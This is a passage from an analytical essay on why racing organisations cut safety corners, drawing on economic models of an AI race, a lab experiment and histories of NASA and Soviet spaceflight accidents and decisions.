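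This result supports the glory view, although Polborn does not discuss prestige. If a slight advantage nearly guarantees victory, the prize can be tiny compared with the danger.

In Polborn's model, too, the risk is highest with two players, as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss. With five players, the risk in the first example falls from about 7% to 4.5%, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

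In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from Polborn's earlier model. Firms in the new model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk rises. In the earlier model, restrictions used no resources and only reduced competitive strength. The effect of adding rivals therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has settled with data.

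When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if artificial general intelligence arrives. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

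In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to measure how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from the fact that each AI company bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, three racing companies go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

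Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of this gap in risk. Its share depends on the order of removal, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That average drops to 44% if the racing risk starts at 25%.

These figures do not show that real companies race for the prize. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever the other causes cannot explain. Gan describes the prize as commercial leadership, but a desire for fame would fit the same equations.

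### A worked example

The earlier calculation about skipping a safety test can be extended to show when prestige changes the decision. The numbers are only an illustration, in arbitrary units. *M* now stands for the whole material prize. The winner gets all of it plus the prestige, *P*, while the runner-up gets a share *s* of the material prize and no prestige. The first-place premium is then

*F* = (1 − *s*)*M* + *P*

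*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a similar quantity, the winner's advantage, in a model of two countries. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage.

Suppose that two equal rivals each have a one-half chance of winning if both are careful. If one of them goes fast, its chance rises to *w*, but it adds a probability *d* of suffering a loss *C*. Speed pays if

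(*w* − ½) × *F* > *d* × *C*

Let *M* be 100, *w* be 0.75 and *d* be 0.1.

| Runner-up's share | Prestige | Possible loss | Gain from speed | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 30 | 2.5 | 3 | Safety |
| 0.9 | 5 | 30 | 3.75 | 3 | Speed |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 | 3 | Speed |
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 26.25 | 3 | Speed |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.75 | 100 | Safety |
| 0 | 5 | 1,000 | 26.25 | 100 | Safety |

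When the runner-up gets 90% of the material prize, speed is the better choice if prestige is worth more than 2. That is only a fiftieth of *M*, but it is enough because the material reason to come first was already nearly strong enough. When the winner takes everything, the material prize is enough by itself, so prestige doesn't change the choice. When the possible loss is 1,000, prestige would have to be worth more than 400 to make speed the better choice.

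Prestige therefore matters most when the winner and runner-up get similar material benefits and the person deciding has fairly little to lose, as Khrushchev perhaps did.

The rival can reason in the same way. If going fast against a careful opponent wins 75% of the time, then staying careful against a fast opponent wins only 25% of the time, and speeding up again adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning. Both therefore go fast, which returns each to a one-half chance of winning but adds an expected loss of 3 for each. With a prestige of 5, both would have been better off if both had stayed careful.

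It is less clear that an enormous loss would stop a race. Fudenberg and Koh reach a conclusion similar to the last two rows of the table. In their model, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race when the danger is low. Racing and restraint are both possible when it is intermediate, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high enough. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so each has a reason to pause and can expect its rival to have one too.

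*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion for a winner-take-all race. If a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, its size doesn't affect a developer's choice between going first and letting a rival go first, because the developer expects the same loss whoever builds the AI.

In the worked example, the difference comes from *d*, which is only the danger that a racer's own haste adds. Someone who thinks a reckless rival will probably cause the disaster anyway may put *d* at 0.003 instead of 0.1. The expected loss from a catastrophe of 1,000 is then 3 again, so a prestige of 5 is enough to make haste worthwhile. The size of the catastrophe therefore deters people only if they believe their own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely.

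### An experiment with an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did.

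A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied got half each. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

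The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour in the race, but it did not. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

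The effects in the paper's title come from exploratory analysis: the researchers looked for them after seeing these results. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, starting with the second round. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. In the two full models, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers originally planned, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

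The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next. This effect was barely significant in the full model that included a player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the full model that left it out (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being ahead was slightly in the opposite direction.

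The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people respond to a rival's recklessness, and less to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless. Nobody played alone, so the experiment cannot show whether having a rival at all makes people less careful.

The experiment also does not isolate glory, because players had a good financial reason to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins and can expect about 99 units, even in the 90% version, since one Unsafe choice in nine brings only a 10% risk of a setback. The experiments on rank without pay come closer to testing glory, but they do not involve a technology race.

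*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested AI language models in the same game and found that they tended to adopt more extreme policies than people did. Simulated players would therefore be a poor substitute for human players in this kind of research.

### Prestige as a signal of power

The worked example treats prestige and material benefits as separate rewards, but they may not be separate if space firsts are a costly signal of military strength, as one reply to O'Keefe suggested. Such a signal is convincing when a weak actor could not send it. Any government can claim to have good rockets, but it needs them to put a heavy spacecraft into orbit. On this argument, a leader who pursues a first is investing in later power, and some of *P* belongs in *M*.

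States sometimes demonstrate their capabilities to deter rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 served this purpose. Khrushchev's boast about missiles, by contrast, was a bluff, though it came in the same month as Sputnik, which may have made it easier to believe.

Cutting corners makes this kind of signal less reliable. If a government fits three people into a spacecraft by leaving out their spacesuits, an expert who knows this learns more about its willingness to take risks than about its rockets. The feat signals strength only while the shortcut stays secret. The signalling argument can therefore explain why a weaker state would cut corners and hide it, because doing so would make it look stronger than it is.

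People value coming first even by a small margin, which is one reason to doubt the signalling argument. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. A four-month delay reveals little about the long-term balance of power, so if people admired satellites only as evidence of strength, the American satellite should have earned nearly as much admiration as Sputnik. A steep drop in admiration between the two would suggest that people value firsts for their own sake. A defender of the argument could reply that onlookers take a lead in one technology as a sign of a lead in others.

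The argument would also be weaker if a leader chose a spectacular feat over a duller one that gave foreign governments better evidence of the country's strength, or went ahead while expecting foreign experts to see through it. The studies of pilots and traders already show that some people take risks for rank when it signals nothing useful to anyone, but governments may behave differently from individuals.

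South Africa shows that a state can also want power without prestige. It secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. When a feat is public, private records may help show whether a leader wanted glory or influence over foreign governments, since a leader seeking influence would have had reason to ask advisers what those governments were likely to conclude.

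## The view that organisations cut corners under any deadline

On the organisational view, a deadline can come from a budget or a promise to Congress as well as from a race. A large organisation then has to meet it through contractors, routines and meetings. Safety measures are lost along the way because people who doubt that something is safe cannot influence decisions.

NASA lost three astronauts in a ground test in 1967, at the height of the race to the Moon. It lost seven more people on the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986 and seven on Columbia in 2003, both times when no rival was close.

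### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in sections. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between the sections to keep hot gas from escaping, and the second ring was a backup for the first. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night, both rings failed in a joint of Challenger's right booster. Flame burned through, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

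The joint had been giving trouble for years. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), managers at NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk".

According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, social scientists at first blamed the disaster on groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, looked further back than the last meeting before the launch. It described the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal.

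In her account, the same sequence kept repeating. It began with a sign of danger, such as the erosion of an O-ring on the second Shuttle flight in 1981, when the design allowed for none. Engineers formally acknowledged the problem, examined the damage and found what they thought was the cause. They then judged that the joint would still hold, and managers officially accepted the risk. The Shuttle flew again and returned safely, which seemed to confirm the decision.

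Each time people accepted some damage, it became easier to accept more, because they compared new damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan explains in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that they kept expanding the bounds of acceptable risk. In 1985 a first ring failed completely and gas damaged the backup. NASA imposed a formal constraint that barred the Shuttle from flying until somebody had dealt with the problem, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, waived it for flight after flight.

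The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which had the worst leak they had found past a first ring. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and the NASA managers did not accept that cold was the cause. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

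Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favour of the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

The engineers had a better case than they presented, because their charts left out most of the flights without damage. When the commission later plotted all the flights, it found that the rings had suffered damage on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. Nobody had put these figures together before the meeting. NASA usually expected a contractor to prove that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

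The senior officials who gave the final approval did not know about the recent trouble with the rings, Thiokol's initial recommendation against launching, or its engineers' continuing opposition. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The managers at Marshall and Thiokol cut a corner that night, since they overrode a measure they knew their own experts wanted. The earlier waivers are harder to judge. Vaughan argues that the managers made a disastrous mistake but did not commit misconduct, since they followed NASA's procedures and believed their own analysis. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, judged them more harshly. He compared their reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little reason to feel safe about the next. He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged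 from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest.

This gap also matters for the other two views, because normalisation lowers people's estimate of *b*, the added chance of an accident in the earlier calculation. For a manager who sincerely believes that the danger is 1 in 100,000, keeping to the timetable is reason enough to launch, even without a great prize or much glory.

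### Deadlines without a rival

NASA had promised that the Shuttle would make spaceflight cheap and routine. The Shuttle flew nine times in 1985, and NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission found that NASA was cutting back its safety programmes while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights was building.

The Shuttle competed to some extent with Ariane, a European rocket that launched commercial satellites. But Challenger was carrying a NASA communications satellite, and a delay of a few days would not have let a rival get ahead. Prestige is a more plausible motive, because the crew included Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, and President Reagan was due to address Congress that evening. The commission looked into rumours of outside pressure to launch and found no such pressure.

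That finding is stronger evidence against a telephone call from the White House than against pressure that people had absorbed over the years. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan describes how circumstances outside an organisation trickle down through it in subtle ways. An engineer may know that the agency needs more flights to protect its budget even if nobody mentions the budget in a meeting.

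Columbia is the better evidence that a deadline can lead an organisation to cut corners without a race. During the Shuttle's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The design requirements did not allow foam to break off, but it had done so on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried to get pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth and destroyed the Shuttle.

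The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) described intense schedule pressure from an "artificial requirement" to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, NASA had agreed this date with Congress in 2001 to ease concern about the station, which was late and over budget. NASA was not racing another country to deliver the section.

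*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the admiral who led the board, as saying that every manager at the agency denied there was any schedule pressure, while everyone at the working level reported a lot of it. The managers may have been sincere, since someone who mentions a date in every meeting may think of it as a goal even when the people who have to meet it take it as an order.

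The board also concluded that poor concern for unexpected faults, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had all returned by 2003, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Spaceflight Now quotes the board as saying that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". NASA had repaired the joint and changed its organisation after 1986, so a known technical fault cannot explain why so many of the same problems returned.

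Still, the two reports show only how schedule pressure and silence contributed to these accidents, not how often such conditions lead to one. Inquiries of this kind begin with a disaster and work backwards. Columbia's last flight was the Shuttle's 113th, and 111 of those flights brought their crews home, many under similar pressure. No board spent months interviewing people about the successful flights.

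### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were in an Apollo capsule on the launch pad, rehearsing for the flight now known as Apollo 1, which was less than a month away. The rocket beneath them held no fuel. A fire broke out in the cabin, probably because of an electrical fault, and killed all three.

On the ground, engineers had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. In space the pressure would have been only about a third as high. NASA had chosen pure oxygen because the equipment for it was simpler and lighter than for a mixture of gases. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure of the fire held it shut. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open all the hatches.

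The Apollo 204 Review Board, which NASA set up to investigate the fire, found that the organisations responsible for the test had failed to identify it as hazardous. NASA's safety office at the Kennedy Space Center considered this the key to the whole report, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a NASA history. Because nobody had classed the test as hazardous, the centre had not taken the usual precautions. The Senate committee that investigated the accident noted, in a report on NASA's website, that no fire or medical rescue teams were in attendance.

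The only explanation the committee received for the oversight was that NASA officials believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. They were confident in large part because the agency had used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules without a fatal fire. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige, a manager at General Electric, had warned Joseph Shea, who ran the capsule programme, not to trust that record too much. This closely resembles what happened with the O-rings, except that this time the country was racing to the Moon.

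NASA had also had broader warnings about the contractor. Late in 1965 Samuel Phillips, the air force general who directed Apollo, took a team to North American Aviation, which was building the capsule and one of the rocket's stages. In December he wrote to the company's president that he was not satisfied with either. In its notes, his team criticised late deliveries, rising costs and poor quality control. NASA had not told Congress about the review, which became public only after the fire. When a senator asked about it in February 1967, NASA's head, James Webb, did not seem to know what the senator meant.

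The Phillips review shows that someone senior had looked for problems and found them. It is weaker evidence that anyone ignored a warning about this particular danger, and the Senate committee concluded that the problems it found had not led to the accident. Even so, the capsule was unfinished when North American delivered it in August 1966, with 113 significant engineering changes outstanding.

The race is part of the explanation, because it made people willing to accept an unfinished capsule and keep changing it at the launch site. But NASA had chosen the oxygen and the inward-opening hatch years earlier, more for weight and simplicity than because of the Soviets. Most of what went wrong was a failure to see the danger, which is not strictly corner-cutting. The closest example was the flammable material in the cabin. The crew complained about it in August 1966 and Shea told his staff to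 have it removed, but a great deal was still there in January.

### A pause in the middle of a race

After the fire, NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months. North American fitted the capsule with a hatch that opened outwards in seconds and replaced much of the flammable material. NASA filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for launches. It also flew three uncrewed Apollo missions. Apollo 7 carried the first Apollo crew into orbit in October 1968, and nine months later Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon.

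So an organisation in a race could stop for a long time and still win. NASA was also lucky. In April 1967 the Soviets launched Soyuz 1 over objections, lost the cosmonaut aboard, and then stopped crewed flights too. NASA could not have counted on this when its own pause began. NASA's pause was shorter than those after the Shuttle accidents, 32 months after Challenger and almost 30 after Columbia. The race may have made NASA resume crewed flights sooner, but the repairs were too different for the comparison to show whether it did.

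A race also brings money. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending in 1966, but less than 1% in 1986 and 2003. When it no longer had a rival to beat, NASA had to promise savings and frequent flights to keep its funding.

The flight after Apollo 7 may have been the biggest risk NASA had knowingly taken. In August 1968 the lunar lander was running late, so George Low, who had replaced Shea, proposed sending the next crew to the Moon without it that December. The Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, never with a crew. On the second flight it shook violently, two engines stopped early and another failed to restart in space. Without the lander's engine as a backup, the astronauts would depend on a single engine to get home from lunar orbit.

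American intelligence reports suggested that the Soviets might soon send people round the Moon, and in September an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft flew round it and returned to Earth. NASA was therefore in at least as much danger of being beaten as before the fire, but it reached its decision differently.

Low first took the idea to the people responsible for the spacecraft, the rocket, the crew and mission control, and asked them to look for reasons not to do it. Webb and George Mueller, the head of crewed spaceflight, were sceptical. They let planning go ahead but would not commit before Apollo 7 had flown. Engineers traced the rocket's faults and tested the repairs on the ground. In November, after Apollo 7 had succeeded, NASA's managers questioned the main contractors and compared a flight in Earth orbit, a single loop round the Moon and a full lunar orbit. Thomas Paine, by then running the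 agency, approved the lunar orbit, and Apollo 8 left on 21 December.

NASA had originally planned to test the lander in Earth orbit before going to the Moon, so Low's proposal removed a step. It was still a reasoned risk, because people who could have refused saw the evidence and had months to object. The decision is easier to defend because Apollo 8 succeeded. If the engine had failed, a commission would probably have written about a rushed change of plan under pressure from a rival. But it would also have found that the officials who approved the launch knew about the main dangers, unlike those who approved Challenger's.

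### The present race to the Moon

The United States and China both plan to land people on the Moon by 2030. NASA's Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, the first people to make the trip since 1972. China's latest crewed flight, Shenzhou-24, took off for the country's space station on 25 November carrying three people, including the station's first foreign visitor, according to Xinhua's *China launches Shenzhou-24 spaceship to Tiangong space station with first foreign astronaut* (2026). NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, calls the contest "a real space race" in an interview with Gohd, *'I think we will prevail'* (2026), and thinks the competition is closer than in the 1960s.

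At the start of 2026, NASA planned to land on the Moon with Artemis III. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, rated that plan as high risk in its annual report in February. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the panel objected to a "stacking of firsts". The mission would have included the first use of SpaceX's lander and of new spacesuits, the first landing near the lunar South Pole and the first docking of the crew's capsule with that lander near the Moon. The lander would also have needed refuelling in space, which nobody had done on that scale. The panel wanted NASA to keep schedule pressure from overriding efforts to reduce the risk.

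Two days after the report came out, NASA changed the plan. Artemis III will now practise docking with the landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and Artemis IV is due to make the landing in 2028. NASA had also delayed Artemis II from February to April to repair propellant leaks and a fault in the rocket's upper stage. Neither decision fits the idea that a close rival always makes an organisation careless. But NASA added a test flight without moving the landing beyond 2028, so it must do more work in the same time.

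In March NASA's inspector general, its independent auditor, found gaps in the planned tests of the landers and in studies of how a crew might survive an accident. NASA would also have no way to rescue astronauts stranded on the Moon, as was true during Apollo, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026).

The panel was still worried in October. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel will ask NASA to re-examine the landing mission. NASA requires each lander to land once without a crew and then restart its engine, but not to take off and return to lunar orbit, which the astronauts' lives will depend on. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, also said the panel had heard that supplying enough propellant for one landing would take 22 launches.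 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, put the number at six to eight. SpaceX is developing its lander from its Starship rocket, which had reached orbit for the first time only in September.

The next day NASA (2026) confirmed that it was aiming for 2028. Isaacman said in a speech that NASA would not delude itself into believing that "more time, more money, and flying less" made its work safer (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). He wants to follow the Apollo programme, which went from Apollo 7 to the first landing in nine months. He has also said NASA will not compromise on safety, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*.

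He has a point about flying less, since test flights reveal faults that reviews miss, and the panel itself wants NASA to keep flying regularly. But the nine months came after a 20-month halt during which NASA rebuilt the capsule, and they included three more crewed flights, two of which tested the lander.

China plans to do more without a crew. Wall (2026) reports in *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030'* that China will test its new capsule in Earth orbit in 2027, and that its lander is to touch down on the Moon and take off again in 2028. The two spacecraft are to rehearse the whole mission in 2029. In *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026), Wang Xiang, a deputy chief designer of the programme, says its principles are to try things near Earth first where possible and to fly each mission without a crew before flying it with one.

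China, which has never landed anyone on the Moon, plans to test its lander more thoroughly than NASA requires its contractors to test theirs. But Smith (2026) points out in *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon* that China does not seem to plan crewed test flights like those of Apollo and Artemis. It is also not yet clear whether China will keep to the parts of its plan that it has not flown, and outsiders hear much less about disputes inside its programme than about those at NASA.

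NASA has not cut a corner merely by proposing a risky mission, and it may still add the tests. It would be cutting one if it overrode the panel's advice and launched without them. If it instead showed in detail why the tests were unnecessary, the decision would look more like the one on Apollo 8.

### What a rival adds

The American landing date reflects the presidential term as well as competition with China. Isaacman wants to land before President Trump leaves office in January 2029, while China's target would give NASA most of 2029 as well. If China keeps to its plan, the end of the term is the earlier deadline.

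Challenger and Columbia show that an organisation can override its engineers when no rival is near. A rival may still make a difference, but three accidents are far too few to measure it. In Hill and Stein's research on proteins, which comes closer to measuring it, competition explained only part of the drop in the quality of work on the most promising proteins. If spaceflight is at all similar, removing the rival would reduce the haste but not end it.

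A rival adds a deadline that the organisation cannot renegotiate. NASA could have asked Congress for more time to deliver Node 2, but it could not have asked the Soviets to wait. A rival also makes delay harder to defend inside the organisation, because an engineer who asks for another month appears to be asking the country to lose. But leaders who badly want to win may also pay for more tests and follow the results more closely, since a fatal accident can make them lose the race.

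The organisational view is weakest at explaining where deadlines come from. NASA's managers adopted the flight rate and the Node 2 deadline because they wanted to keep the support of the politicians who paid for the programme, and an agency's good name helps keep that support. Prestige and money can therefore put pressure on an organisation even when it is not racing anyone, and an engineer who objects in a meeting may never learn which of the two was the reason for the date.

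## Who asked for the risks in the Soviet space programme

The claim that prestige is enough to make people cut safety measures began with Soviet spaceflight. The evidence about motives there is unusually rich, because several people in the programme kept diaries and others gave long interviews after the secrecy lifted. They disagree about who wanted the risks.

John Strausbaugh tells the familiar version of the story in *The Wrong Stuff* (2024), the book behind the podcast that O'Keefe heard. His summary for the blog The Page 99 Test, *John Strausbaugh's "The Wrong Stuff"* (2024), describes "propaganda-crazed political leaders" driving on engineers who improvise against the odds. Kirkus Reviews liked the book and repeated its view that Khrushchev cared more about propaganda victories than space exploration, although he also wanted the technology for missiles. Publishers Weekly, in its review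 *The Wrong Stuff*, called the account "buzzy yet unbalanced" and complained that Strausbaugh relied heavily on second-hand sources. The National Space Society, an American group that promotes spaceflight, said the book's picture of Soviet bumblers had "little basis in reality".

Asif Siddiqi, a historian at Fordham University, used Soviet documents, diaries and interviews for *Challenge to Apollo* (2000). He argues that Khrushchev never ordered a launch on a whim and worried more about missiles and money than about cosmonauts. Much of the drive to beat the Americans came from Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, whose bureau built the rockets and the crewed capsules. Siddiqi writes that Korolev had an "almost pathological desire to be first".

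### What Khrushchev would pay for

Siddiqi's best evidence is Khrushchev's reluctance to pay for a Moon landing. In June 1963 Korolev showed Khrushchev drawings of a rocket and a lunar spacecraft, and estimated the cost at ten to twelve billion roubles. According to Khrushchev's son Sergei, who was there, his father was enthralled until he heard the price, and then promised only to think about it. The country was in an agricultural crisis and increasingly relied on imported grain. That autumn Khrushchev talked to Sergei about going to the Moon jointly with the Americans, and said in public that he did not want to compete in sending people there "without thorough preparation". His government did not commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy had.

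Sergei Khrushchev later said that his father wanted to be ahead of the Americans, "but for free". He is not a neutral witness, because he was defending his father and had worked for Vladimir Chelomey, a designer who competed with Korolev for the same money. But the budgets support his account. In 1964 Korolev's bureau received 23 million of the 45 million roubles it had requested for its Moon rocket. The defence ministry, which was supposed to pay, preferred to spend on missiles.

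This does not mean that Khrushchev was indifferent to prestige. He took credit for the flights in his speeches, and the designers knew he could cut off their support. A leader with that power may get spectacular flights without ordering them, because designers who need his money have a reason to offer them.

### Three men in a capsule built for one

By 1964 the Soviets had put six people into orbit, one at a time, in a capsule called Vostok. NASA was preparing Gemini, a two-seat craft that could change orbit and stay up for two weeks. Soyuz, the Soviet craft that might have matched Gemini, was behind schedule, and the flights Korolev had planned for his four remaining Vostoks would have looked feeble by comparison. The solution was to put three people into a Vostok.

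Most accounts say that the flight was Khrushchev's idea. Korolev's deputy, Vasily Mishin, recalled in 1990 that Khrushchev had ordered it by telephone, and another engineer claims to have been in Korolev's office when the call came. The best evidence from the time is the diary of Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general in charge of cosmonaut training. On 5 February 1964 he wrote that Korolev had received the order the day before, because Soyuz would not fly that year and the Americans might overtake them. Korolev was distressed and said that nobody could convert the capsule in a few months. But Kamanin did not record who had given the order, and in March he listed Korolev himself among the four people who had started the project.

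Sergei Khrushchev said that the idea was Korolev's. Konstantin Feoktistov, the leading developer of Vostok, in effect agreed. Anatoly Zak's *Voskhod*, on RussianSpaceWeb, reports his recollection that Korolev was the first to ask him about fitting in two or even three people. It also points out that the telephone story does not explain why Nikita Khrushchev would have demanded three people rather than four or five, unless Korolev had already told him what might be possible.

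Siddiqi thinks someone in the Party or the government probably did give an order. The order may have come from Leonid Brezhnev, who then oversaw the space programme for the Party, or from an official below him. Siddiqi does not think the evidence is good enough to show that Khrushchev gave it. The accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, since Korolev could have raised the idea in 1963 and still been dismayed when he was later ordered to carry it out by a deadline.

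Strausbaugh and Siddiqi disagree much less about the spacecraft, which officials named Voskhod so that it would pass for a new design. Stuttaford's *Those Crazy Cosmonauts*, drawing on Strausbaugh's book, describes a Vostok with almost everything stripped out and a crew in woollen leisure suits. Siddiqi explains how the engineers came to accept this. Feoktistov and his colleagues argued that a three-man Vostok would be unsafe and that waiting for Soyuz would be better. In February 1964 Korolev told them that if they could design one, an engineer from the bureau would get one of the seats. Feoktistov remembered this as a very seductive offer, and the team produced sketches within days.

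Feoktistov himself got the seat. Doctors produced documents to show that he was unfit to fly, but the deputy health minister signed a certificate in his favour, under pressure from Korolev.

The capsule could not fit three people in spacesuits, and it had no room for ejection seats. Vostok cosmonauts had relied on the ejection seat to escape if the rocket failed, and also used it in a normal landing. Korolev ordered an escape rocket that could pull the whole capsule clear, but it was not ready in time and he decided to launch without it. His engineers wrote in their design plan that it would be "difficult" to rescue the crew in the first 25 to 44 seconds of the flight. Siddiqi thinks "impossible" would have been more accurate. After those first seconds, the capsule could separate from the rocket and come down by parachute.

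The engineers also expected Voskhod to lose 180 litres of air a minute, compared with 50 on Vostok, and the crew would be safe in orbit for one day at most. In August Kamanin wrote in his diary that each man would have a fifth of the space and air that a Vostok cosmonaut had, and that safety in general was considerably worse.

The bureau did add sprung couches, small rockets that would fire just above the ground to soften the landing, and a second braking engine. If a Vostok's engine had failed, the craft would eventually have fallen back to Earth by itself, but a Voskhod crew would have died before their craft came down.

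The crewed programme was so poorly resourced that Korolev had no spare capsule for landing trials. He took Vostok 2, which had already flown in space, from the bureau's museum, and on 6 September 1964 his team dropped it from an aircraft. The parachute hatch failed to open, and the capsule smashed into the ground. Engineers found a fault in the hatch's release circuit and rebuilt the circuit. Korolev watched a successful drop on 5 October, and the next day an uncrewed Voskhod took off with three mannequins aboard. It landed safely a day later. On 12 October Feoktistov flew with Vladimir Komarov, an air force pilot, and Boris Yegorov, a doctor. They returned unhurt the next day.

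Siddiqi warns that the design work was much less hurried than Western historians usually say. Most of the major changes came from plans the bureau had drawn up in 1963 for longer Vostok flights. The launch also slipped from August to October, mainly so that engineers could fix the parachute system, which shows that meeting the date did not override every other concern. But the delay carried little risk of NASA getting ahead, since Gemini did not fly with a crew until March 1965.

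Voskhod 1 still cut corners, because the bureau's own engineers had called the idea unsafe and Korolev launched without an escape system he had ordered himself. The flight also partly answers the objection that Khrushchev had little to lose, because Korolev and Feoktistov had a lot to lose. Korolev had fought for this particular crew and was apparently so nervous at the launch that he shook. He might well have lost his programme if the flight had ended in disaster. Feoktistov risked even more by flying. He knew the capsule as well as anyone alive and thought it dangerous, but changed his mind for the chance to ride in it. His reward may have been the experience of spaceflight as much as glory, but it was not money or power.

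### A Moon rocket that nobody had test-fired

Rocket engineers normally bolt a new stage to a stand on the ground and fire it before its first flight. By March 1963 Korolev, Mishin and their colleague Sergei Kryukov were considering skipping this test for the first stage of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket. At the time, the stage was planned to have 24 engines, and the Soviet Union had no stand big enough to hold it.

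Participants disagree about whether the bureau chose to skip the test or had to accept a decision from above, but they agree that the main reason was lack of money. Siddiqi also cites lack of time, because Korolev could not bear the N1 appearing much later than the American Saturn V. Vladimir Vakhnichenko, a senior engineer on the project, later said that they had broken an unwritten law of rocket building. Designers of smaller missiles could afford 40 or 50 launches while they found the faults, but each N1 was far too big and expensive for that.

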